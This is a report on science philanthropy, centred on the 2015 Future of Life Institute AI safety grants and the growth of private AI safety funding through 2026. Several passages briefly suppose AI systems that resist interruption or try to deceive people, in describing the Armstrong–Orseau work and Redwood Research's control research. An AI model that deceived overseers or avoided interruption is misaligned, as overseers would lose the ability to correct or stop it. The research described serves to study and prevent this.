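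Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no clear effect on untenured professors. Doubling a grant's length raised the chance of choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more for tenured professors than for untenured ones. Young professors still face a tenure decision, however long the grant. This supports funding tenured positions as well as projects, at least if the donor wants young researchers to take risks.

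On average, the professors would give up only about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year, so an extra year gives them little extra reason to apply. It may still help a funder whose winners would otherwise go back to their old subjects.

Professors in the survey reported what they expected to do. Only about 3 per cent of those contacted completed it, although respondents resembled the rest in funding and publications. An earlier comparison of real grants found larger effects. Biomedical scientists with awards from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, changed direction more often than scientists with NIH grants. But the institute's awards were larger, longer and less restrictive, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of these differences mattered.

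### Where philanthropic money goes

Seed funders look for neglected subjects, but science philanthropy as a whole does not seem to. In *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, Murray found that philanthropy supplied almost 30 per cent of the annual research money at leading universities. Much of the donated money went to translational medicine, which turns laboratory findings into treatments. She warned that donors may ignore other important fields, and said federal agencies should consider donors' preferences when setting their own.

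Other counts of philanthropy's share are much lower. AAU, an association of American research universities, attributes 9 per cent of university research spending in financial year 2024 to a group of sources that includes non-profit organisations. It attributes another 26 per cent, or $30.2 billion, to the universities themselves. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Murray counted income from endowments that donors had reserved for research, while a university that spends such income may report it as its own money. She also looked only at leading universities, which have the richest donors.

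On any of these figures, donors could not take over the government's role. Hujber, summarising a report by the Science Philanthropy Alliance, puts federal support for research at universities and non-profit institutes at $58.6 billion in 2023. URA's *Research Policy Forum on Philanthropic Investment in University Research* (2026) reports that speakers at a 2026 meeting of research universities made the same point. They thought philanthropy does most good when it fills gaps and starts work that others can later expand. Their supporting examples are biased towards successes, as are the histories of individual fields.

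### Whether private and public money attract each other

The best measurements of crowding in and crowding out track how private donors respond to public money. In *Research grants crowding out and crowding in donations to higher education*, Gannaway, Heutel and Price used a record of every private donation to a large public university from 1938 to 2012. When the university won NSF research grants, more people gave, but the average gift was smaller. Grants from other federal agencies had neither effect.

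A government that starts to fund a young field should not assume that donors will leave. But the evidence for this comes from gifts to whole universities, many from former students, who may have taken an NSF grant as a sign of quality. A foundation that pays for most of a small field can more easily cut its budget to match what the government adds.

There is less evidence about the opposite direction, which is what donors who make seed grants want to know about. This effect is hard to measure because foundations try to choose promising subjects, which governments might have chosen a few years later anyway. A study would need foundation grants that went to some subjects and not others more or less by chance, as NIH's budgets did for Myers's applicants.

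There is better evidence that private money can attract public money through lobbying. Myers cites research by Hegde and Sampat showing that lobbying by patient groups strongly influenced which diseases members of Congress mentioned when they approved NIH's budget. NIH often issued targeted calls on those diseases afterwards. NIH staff told Myers that congressional offices also pressed their requests by telephone and in person.

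The lobbyists did not always get a separate programme. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for research on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader funding call that also covered drug-resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses, so scientists who had never worked on Zika could compete for the same money.

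## The 2015 grants for AI safety research

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity that relied almost entirely on volunteers, hosted a meeting of 79 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss where AI was heading and what could go wrong. Six months later it announced 37 grants from the first formal call for proposals in AI safety research. The grants are a useful test of seed funding because the funders published the amounts, their reasons and a frank review. But other events, including the founding of OpenAI, drew people to the subject at about the same time.

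### From a conference to a call for proposals

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the conference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the talks ranged from AI's effect on jobs to the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves so quickly that they far surpass human abilities. The organisers kept journalists out. All three founders of the AI company DeepMind helped plan the programme, as did Google's director of research and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. So some leading developers took AI safety seriously before anyone offered grants.

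Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft of an open letter, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dewey worked. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want, as well as on making them more capable. About 8,600 people had signed it by the end of the year, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI.

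The institute later based its call for proposals on a longer research agenda that accompanied the letter. The computer science part of the call covered four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means checking that the specification is what people wanted. A delivery robot that provably takes the shortest route passes verification, but it fails validity if that route runs through a flower bed. Security means preventing people from manipulating the system, and control means keeping people in charge once it is running.

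Elon Musk, who had spoken at the conference, then gave the institute $10 million. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, announced the gift on 15 January and expected most of it to pay for technical research (CSER, 2015). Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of a few hundred words. The institute invited those with the better summaries to submit full proposals by 17 May and announced the winners on 1 July.

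According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 300 researchers asked for $105 million, about fifteen times what the institute awarded. The report gives the total awarded as $7.1 million, but the individual grants it lists add up to $6.7 million. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million.

After the first round, $4 million of Musk's gift remained. The institute made ten more grants in 2018 with $2 million from Musk (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). The second round focused on AI with the full range of human abilities.

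### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Open Philanthropy followed the call for proposals from the beginning, in case good ones went unfunded. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. The foundation eventually contributed $1,186,000. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), it wanted good research, but it also wanted the academics who applied to feel they had spent their time well. A talented applicant whose strong proposal was rejected might never try the subject again.

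There was also a practical reason. The institute had to spend Musk's money at a rate of $2 million a year for three years. If a one-year project took $150,000 of the first year's money, the same amount would probably go unspent in each of the next two years, because most applicants wanted equal payments every year. Open Philanthropy put no such condition on its money, and its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

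About eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. If all eight depended on its money, they cost it about $148,000 each. But the institute might have funded some of them anyway by giving less to the others.

Much of the $105 million requested was for weaker proposals, so the total overstates the unmet demand for funding good research. After the first stage, Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's poll of reviewers had suggested. It later concluded that its $1,186,000 would be enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest. By the panel's judgement, then, the field in 2015 could absorb about $7 million over three years.

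A better-run call for proposals might have found more capacity. The institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it limited overheads, the share a university takes for its running costs, to 15 per cent. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that the low budgets were part of the reason, and that this might help explain why deep learning was under-represented. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, is the basis of today's language models. One exception was a grant of $121,642 to Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech to study when an image-recognition network is likely to be wrong.

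The small size of the field also created conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy disclosed that one applicant was a paid adviser and a friend of several staff members. An employee who took part in the decision was a trustee of an organisation that had submitted two proposals.

### Who received the grants

The largest award, more than a fifth of the money, went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. The field was so small that the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant, worth about £1 million, would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on machines smarter than people.

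Another 32 grants, with a median of about $130,000, paid for research projects. The remaining four paid for workshops, a summit and training. The table lists some of the awards.

| Recipient | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Centre for AI policy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Giving machines the values of the people they serve | $342,727 |
| Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Mathematical theory of safe, highly capable AI | $250,000 |
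| Owain Evans, Oxford | Learning what people want from their imperfect choices | $227,212 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Acting cautiously in situations the designers did not foresee | $200,000 |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Robots that explain their decisions | $200,000 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | Tax policy in an automated economy | $76,318 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Systems that act as a human supervisor would have wanted | $50,000 |
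| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | Teaching AI systems human concepts | $20,000 |

The institute had expected to spend about 50 per cent of the money on computer science, 35 per cent on policy, law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent on education. Sorting the grants by their published summaries gives roughly 60, 33 and 7 per cent. A few are hard to classify, such as a $200,000 project on whether trading algorithms could destabilise financial markets, but more than half the money goes to computer science even without that one.

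The recipients ranged from some of the most senior people in AI to graduate students. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Veloso was a past president. Francesca Rossi, who received $275,000, led the other main international AI association. Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt were still graduate students. Steinhardt received $88,050 for a summer programme for gifted school students.

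Many of the winners were already interested in the subject. Of the 37 lead recipients, 13 appear in the group photograph from the Puerto Rico conference, including Russell, Dietterich, Christiano and Evans. The call also reached people who had not been there, such as Veloso. Attendance is not a reliable sign of whether someone was committed to the subject, however.

A grant of about $50,000 could matter much more to a newcomer than to a professor with several other grants. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her $49,310 grant and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for a part-time researcher for more than a year. Her project, which studies when AI might match human abilities, had urgently needed the money.

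### What the organisers hoped to change

The organisers wanted scientists to be able to work on AI safety without embarrassment, but some press coverage made the subject sound outlandish. Fortune (2015) called the grants an example of the "far-out projects" that Musk enjoyed. The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*, although the article explained that Tegmark mainly wanted scientists to start asking questions. When the institute announced the winners, a new *Terminator* film was about to open, and Tegmark warned that such stories distracted people from the real problems.

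Peer review and well-known recipients helped with this. A charity's worries about intelligent machines were harder for a sceptical computer scientist to ignore once the president of the field's main association had taken a grant to study them. This fits Frickel and Gross's theory that new fields do better with support from high-status scholars. The 300 applications also showed that many researchers would at least write a proposal on the subject if funding was available.

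Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket. He said the main problem at first is acceleration, but once the rocket picks up speed, somebody also has to steer it. The comparison suggests that those who fund AI capability research, including governments, should also fund safety research.

The organisers did not ask for public funding in 2015. The letter's signatories recommended more research without saying who should pay for it. The institute wanted its grants to complement ordinary funding, and told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for NSF, the US military research agency DARPA or a company, and vice versa. This rule was sensible for a $6 million fund because it avoided duplicating other programmes, but it also treated AI safety as separate from the AI research that governments already supported.

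Some people involved did try to reach public funders. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi received $69,000 to hold a summit on AI and jobs, and chose Washington partly so that the heads of funding agencies would come. Tegmark later wrote to Congress in support of a bill on AI research, H.R. 6216, and welcomed its provision for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop methods for assessing AI's risks.

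The first sign of a public response came sooner, when, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), an NSF programme director contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell argued that an NSF call for proposals should include language similar to the institute's. Open Philanthropy also thought that a DARPA programme on AI systems that explain their decisions might be related to interest in the grants, but it had no specific evidence. It came to think that academics like Russell might have more influence over public calls for proposals than it had expected.

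### What the researchers produced

By April 2017 the institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. Neither number measures progress well. The 43 papers include several working papers and a technical report from 2013, two years before the grants. The workshop total includes events that recipients only attended.

Some of the papers introduced ideas that other researchers could build on. Russell's group studied a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's wishes but only the person knows what they are. This gives the robot a reason to watch and learn from the person instead of pursuing a fixed goal. Evans worked on the related problem that people do not always choose what they want. Someone who keeps postponing a dentist's appointment may still value healthy teeth, and a machine that learned only from the delays would get this wrong. Stuart Armstrong at Oxford and Laurent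 Orseau at DeepMind examined how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption.

Other papers, such as one on counting the solutions to logical problems, are hard to tell apart from ordinary computer science. Such work may still make AI systems more reliable, since a method with guaranteed accuracy is safer than one that usually works. But Open Philanthropy became "somewhat more concerned" about relabelling after reading the first year's reports, though it did not say which projects concerned it.

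The workshops may have mattered more than the papers. Steinhardt, Dietterich and others ran one on reliable machine learning at a major conference in June 2016, and a participant reported to the institute that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around the subject. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that had worked on AI risk for years, helped host a 22-day series of workshops attended by more than 50 people from 25 institutions.

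In its review, Open Philanthropy tried to work out which projects the call had made possible. Dewey, who had by then joined its staff, thought four of the 37 were especially likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked good enough that Open Philanthropy would have considered funding them, and they probably would not have happened without the call. Eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. These people would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. At least some of the six policy and strategy projects would probably have gone ahead too.

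The reviewers were not independent, since Dewey had helped write the open letter and run the call. He also had little confidence in his judgements, because nobody had examined the projects in depth. Still, the review is unusually candid for a funder. If Dewey was right, the call clearly made about a quarter of the projects possible, but its effect on the others is uncertain.

Of the eight projects that had been below the cut-off, six went fairly well and two made less progress than expected. Amodei's presence on the panel may have mattered as much as the money. He argued for 11 proposals at the first stage, of which ten went through and four won grants. Open Philanthropy thought the ten would probably have been rejected then without him. One informed reviewer can have a large effect when few people are qualified to judge the work.

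Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. The institute funded these projects through a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for recipients to plan their hiring. Grants of this size could help someone who already wanted to do the work, but they were far below Myers's estimate of what it would cost to get a typical scientist to change research topics.

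### Where the recipients went

Several of the younger recipients stayed in AI safety research. Christiano joined OpenAI, where he helped develop a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of their behaviour. He later founded a research organisation and led AI safety work for the US government. Evans now runs a research group that studies deception and other unwanted behaviour in language models. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and continued working to make AI systems reliable.

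Long Ouyang received $99,750 to study software that writes programs from a user's examples. He complained that such software could be literally correct but unhelpful. A user who asked for a word starting with "a" might get just the word "a". He was later lead author on OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which dealt with much the same problem on a far larger scale.

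Other recipients moved away or continued with their existing subjects. Veloso left for JPMorgan in 2018 to lead its AI research. André Platzer, who had received $200,000 to extend his software for proving that cars and aircraft behave safely, kept working on such proofs. The largest grant did not give the field a permanent home at Oxford, because Bostrom's institute there closed in 2024.

The recipients' successful careers are weak evidence that the grants worked. Christiano, Evans and Steinhardt had all attended the Puerto Rico conference before the institute had any grants to offer, and they probably would have stayed interested in AI safety without one. Amodei became one of the most prominent people in the field without a grant from the round.

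### How much credit the grants deserve

The results of the grants cannot have led to the founding of OpenAI in December 2015, because most of the funded projects had begun only about three months earlier. The conference may have contributed, since Musk and the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever both attended it and then helped found OpenAI, but Musk was already advising CSER on the dangers of AI. DeepMind's founders had helped to organise the conference, so their interest in safety did not depend on the grants either.

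AI was also improving quickly. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, years earlier than many experts had expected. Such results gave researchers a reason to think about more capable systems even without a grant. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had already brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014.

The conference and the letter may have done more per dollar than the grants. The institute spent about 5 per cent of its $2.9 million budget for 2015, or roughly $145,000, on conferences, mostly the one in Puerto Rico. Musk's gift followed within two weeks. The letter cost very little and gave NSF's programme director a reason to contact Russell. If the main goal was respectability, the institute had achieved much of it before it made any grants.

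The call got 300 researchers to write down what they would do about AI safety, which a letter could not have done. In Sweden, rejected applicants moved towards the subject of a call as quickly as winners did. If the same happened here, the call influenced many more people than the 37 teams it funded. But some of the roughly 260 unsuccessful applicants may have dropped the subject at once, and it is hard for outsiders to check because Open Philanthropy could not publish their proposals.

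The grants deserve the most credit for small projects that had few other sources of money, such as Grace's, and for the nine that Dewey thought would not otherwise have happened. They probably also brought some academic work forward by a year or two. They deserve much less credit for the safety teams at AI companies, which had rich backers and their own reasons to hire researchers.

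## Private money for AI safety research since 2015

Donors gave about $9 million for AI safety work in 2017. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million. Both figures come from *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient. They imply that giving grew by an average of at least 60 per cent a year. The number of people in the field grew much more slowly, and nobody has good evidence on how many of them joined because of the money.

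### How much donors have given

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects figures for 13 funders up to 1 November 2026. Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund publicly posted proposals, is one of the 13. Many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses from public information.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
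| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund started with Jaan Tallinn's money | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fund for urgent gaps, with several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
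| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund run from Britain and Sweden | No figure | 100 |
| Lightcone Commons | New system for donors to choose grants together | 0 | 45 |
| Four smaller funders | Including Manifund | 7 | 33 |

The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million and the 2026 column to about $1.85 billion. Both totals include some money twice because funders give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is especially uncertain. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes defences against biological and computer attacks, but by November it had not published a list.

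Even the total for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, depends on what counts as AI safety. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and Coefficient expects more than $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover technical research, security and field-building. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher because it combines two of Coefficient's funds, one of which also pays for work on other catastrophic risks. Grantees may take two or three years to spend a large commitment.

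Manifund's database of grants, Trace, goes back to 2003 and records about $2.8 billion of AI safety funding. Manifund compiles it from funders' lists, American tax filings and recipients' disclosures. An AI system assigns most of the subject labels, and Manifund adds its own guesses for funders that do not report. Trace itemises only 9 per cent of one fund's estimated $47 million in grants. 80,000 Hours thinks the true total by mid-2026 was under $5 billion.

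None of these sources covers what AI companies spend on their own safety research. The missing sum could be large, since the companies pay researchers much more than charities do and give them far more computing power. Money that companies give to outsiders is easier to trace. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, set up a fund of just over $10 million for outside research. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million in one round. The fund named no new recipients in the first ten months of 2026 and seems to be closing.

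The totals are also a poor guide to what researchers were working on. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), which lists 323 dated events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, finds that funding and research did not move together over that period.

### Counting the people

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), the best-known headcount, listed organisations and estimated how many full-time staff each one had. The totals were about 300 people in technical research and 100 in policy and other work. The same method gave about 600 and 500 in September 2025. The author used an AI search tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites.

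The technical workforce has grown by about 21 per cent a year since 2010, according to a fitted curve, which means it doubles about every three and a half years. Coefficient's commitments grew faster, doubling between 2024 and 2025.

The 2025 list has obvious errors. Apart Research, a non-profit, appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, figures that look low for companies of their size. A reader from a Berkeley research centre counted about 18 technical staff there, while the list had 10. The same reader pointed out that the method misses many Chinese institutes, as well as academics who work on safety outside safety organisations.

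Other entries are too high. A researcher at a Cambridge centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the risks of advanced AI. The total of 1,100 is a rough count of people at organisations known for AI safety. It probably leaves out more people than it wrongly includes, so the whole field is likely larger.

### How people entered the field

Most of the evidence on how people enter the field comes from the programmes that train them. The best documented is MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 research mentors in each cohort. In one MATS survey, 78 per cent of the alumni who replied were working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Only 1.4 per cent were working on capability research. But fewer than half of the alumni replied, and more than a third of those working on alignment were doing so without an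 employer.

These figures do not show what the alumni would have done without the fellowship. MATS asked participants in its 2023–24 winter programme what they might have done otherwise. About 24 per cent said they might have done alignment research without a mentor, 13 per cent said they might have done it with one, and 21 per cent said they might have taken a job at a technology company that did not work on alignment. Participants could give more than one answer, so between 24 and 37 per cent thought they might have done alignment research anyway.

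BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, traced 342 people who had taken its 2022 course and found 123 working more or less full-time on AI safety, 18 of whom had been doing so before the course. Of the other 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The remaining 20 had not, and BlueDot believes that most of them would be doing something else without the course. On that estimate, the course changed the careers of about 6 per cent of the people who took it and may have saved many others time. Many of the 2015 grant recipients had also been interested in AI safety before anyone paid them.

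*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of AI safety fellowships, says that nobody has measured how many fellows would have entered the field without a fellowship. It says MATS is unusually open, but notes that MATS combined the answers "possibly" and "probably" when it asked alumni about this, and had no comparison group. A later survey had 123 respondents, and MATS (2026) warned that successful alumni were more likely to answer it.

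A better study would be fairly easy to run, because many fellowships reject more than 97 per cent of their applicants. A programme could choose by lottery among applicants it rated equally, then follow both the accepted and the rejected for a few years. The rejected group might do surprisingly well, as rejected applicants did in the Swedish study of targeted calls.

### One main funder, and the loss of another

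Coefficient supplied about 72 per cent of the money in Manifund's 2025 column. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient has been looking for other donors. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025), donors other than the couple provided more than $200 million of its giving across all causes that year.

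The Survival and Flourishing Fund was for years the main alternative to Moskovitz's money, but it has become less independent of him. Its main round in 2026 recommended $63.1 million in grants. Tallinn provided $34.1 million, about what the whole fund gave in 2025, and Moskovitz provided $29.0 million. Moskovitz, who already paid for most of the field, therefore accounted for nearly all of the fund's growth.

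Depending on one donor is risky even if that donor stays rich. Good Ventures has stopped funding some of the areas that Coefficient used to support, and grantees in those areas had to look for other funders. The field has also lost a very large donor completely.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund with colleagues in February 2022. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

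To repay FTX's customers, the bankruptcy estate could also ask recipients to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects in the effective altruism movement, agreed to return about $26.8 million. Manifund takes its record of the fund's grants from an archived copy of the fund's website, so Trace may still count money that recipients never received or had to return.

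At first, new donors replaced only a little of this money. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) counted five new grantmaking bodies since the start of 2023. Four of them together planned to give between $8.5 million and $9.7 million that year, about 6 per cent of what the Future Fund had committed in its few months, and some of their money may not have been new. According to a reader's calculation in *Historical EA funding data* (2025), effective altruist grants for existential risks and the long-term future were 13 per cent lower in 2024 than in 2022. That category includes biosecurity, so the figure for AI safety alone may differ.

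Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had money but few staff to give it away. In the months after FTX collapsed, only one person there worked mainly on funding technical AI safety research. Peter Favaloro, who later made such grants, agreed that a lack of staff had limited its grantmaking. But he added that when the team looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start.

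The field kept growing after FTX collapsed. The 2025 headcount includes 14 technical organisations founded in 2022, 10 founded in 2023 and 15 founded in 2024. These figures may understate the harm from the collapse. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and the interest that followed may have hidden the damage. The headcount also leaves out organisations that never opened because their grants fell through.

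The scandal hurt the reputation of effective altruism, which many AI safety donors and researchers supported. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) described the movement as still reckoning with it almost four years later.

### The large grants of 2026

More than half of the catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made date from 2026. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to deceive people, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

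The largest grant went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The $160 million is about 23 times the 2015 round and nearly equals everything Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now.

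Resolution aims to make the theory of alignment more rigorous and to have AI systems do part of the work. A large budget makes more sense for this than it would have a few years ago, because theorists can now use AI systems to search for proofs, which can require expensive computing. One risk is that AI systems may produce arguments faster than people can check whether those arguments apply to real models.

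Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Twelve days after first speaking to Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute he founded to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. In 2015, even the $20,000 grants went through two stages of review. The new process suits a field in which a good researcher may take another job within weeks, but it gives people fewer chances to notice a mistake.

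Small grants sometimes come before large ones. In 2023, four people who choose grants for Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), an appeal for donations, presents this as a success. The early grant probably helped Timaeus get started, but Irving's reputation and plans are a more likely reason for the $160 million.

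In September, Coefficient Giving issued *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for "ambitious AI safety initiatives". Unlike the 2015 call, it seeks founders who will build organisations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million for an early idea, up to $20 million for a young organisation and $200 million or more for expansion. Coefficient particularly hopes to attract staff from leading AI companies.

### Giving expected from AI wealth

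Several donors have promised money that they have not yet given. Jan Beckers, a German investor, has pledged €50 million over three to seven years to his foundation's AI safety fund. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares. Those shares would be worth $5 billion for every $100 billion of Anthropic's market value.

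Such pledges are hard to spend until the owners can sell their shares. In September, Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that people expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to list on the stock market by the end of the year. Anthropic had filed for a listing by early November 2026.

The largest figures are projections. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the two listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spent 10 per cent of that each year, they would give away $37 billion annually. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, used the same assumption when he told Smith to expect "$40-ish billion" a year. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, though it is less than a tenth of all American giving.

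The result depends heavily on how quickly the donors spend. If they spend 5 per cent a year, roughly the legal minimum for an American private foundation, the same assets would provide $18.5 billion. 80,000 Hours gives a range of $37 billion to $100 billion.

Private funding for AI safety research also depends on the price of AI shares. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that money for outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly rises and falls with those companies' value. This certainly affects how far ahead researchers can plan, whether or not it affects their independence. The Future Fund's promises also relied on the value of one young company. Fraud destroyed that money, but an ordinary fall in share prices could also cut AI safety budgets.

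Most of the new wealth is not earmarked for AI safety. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come through Coefficient, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments by late September, but these covered all its programmes, including disease research.

Coefficient expects to give about $2 billion in 2026, around half of it for AI safety. It raised its 2026 budget for charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly work on health in poor countries, from $175 million to $1 billion. It attributed the increase partly to the future giving it expects from Good Ventures and others (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

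Even if only 5 per cent of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, slightly more than the 13 funders in Manifund's table expect to give in total in 2026.

### Whether this is still seed funding

Some of the money is still seed funding. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each, many of them to people trying the field for the first time. Project Tailwind's smaller grants will fund organisations that do not yet exist.

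Much of the money now goes to organisations that donors have supported for years. Coefficient's latest grant to Epoch AI, for example, is a renewal worth more than twice what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years. Coefficient expects to commit more in 2026 than the Whitaker Foundation gave in three decades, although inflation accounts for part of the difference.

Coefficient still describes its work as "seeding", meaning that it prepares organisations to use future money well. It expects this money to come mainly from other private donors. Berger sees philanthropy as a way to build expertise "before the government is ready to regulate", and thinks regulators could later hire the people it has trained. Governments would then benefit from the field without necessarily paying for its research. In the older fields, by contrast, foundations could leave because public money had arrived.

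### Shortages of people and shortages of money

Dividing the $566 million from 2025 by the 1,100 people in that year's headcount gives about $515,000 per person. That is roughly twice the cost per researcher in the earlier hypothetical example, even though governments and companies employ some of the 1,100. The true figure is lower if the headcount misses many people, but the comparison suggests money has become less scarce than it was in 2015. In 2026, the funds also gave more than they had planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had estimated at most $28 million for its main round and gave more than twice that.

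Coefficient's staff think the tightest limit is the number of people who can choose grants. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if Coefficient didn't fill the post, the money would usually stay in an account for another year. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that there are between 30 and 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage.

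A reader who sometimes chooses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted this, naming five well-known organisations that could each use another $10 million and asking why Coefficient did not give it to them. Muehlhauser replied that some groups wanted money from other funders so as to depend less on Coefficient, and that others could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard. He also conceded that some were waiting because his staff had no time to reassess them. The new staff would spend most of their time finding founders for projects that did not yet exist, which takes far more work per dollar than judging applications.

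In his reply, Muehlhauser explains why hiring would help, but he doesn't show that all the delay is necessary. For example, Coefficient could let trusted grantees draw an extra 20 per cent without a new investigation. This would waste some money, but the waste might do less harm than a year's delay.

Small applicants still struggle to get money. In 2026, a programme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and it distributed $1 million to 33 of those. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding the other 58 would have cost less than $2 million, a tiny fraction of Coefficient's budget. Large funders avoid such projects partly because a $30,000 grant can take almost as much staff time to check as a much larger one. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to make 100 to 200 mostly small grants a year, made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. BlueDot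 and a successor fund have taken over some of this work.

Experienced researchers are scarcer than interested beginners. Fellowship programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice the total headcount in 2025. Many organisations cannot hire beginners because they have too few senior researchers to supervise them. Another large fellowship programme might therefore mainly produce more unsuccessful job applicants.

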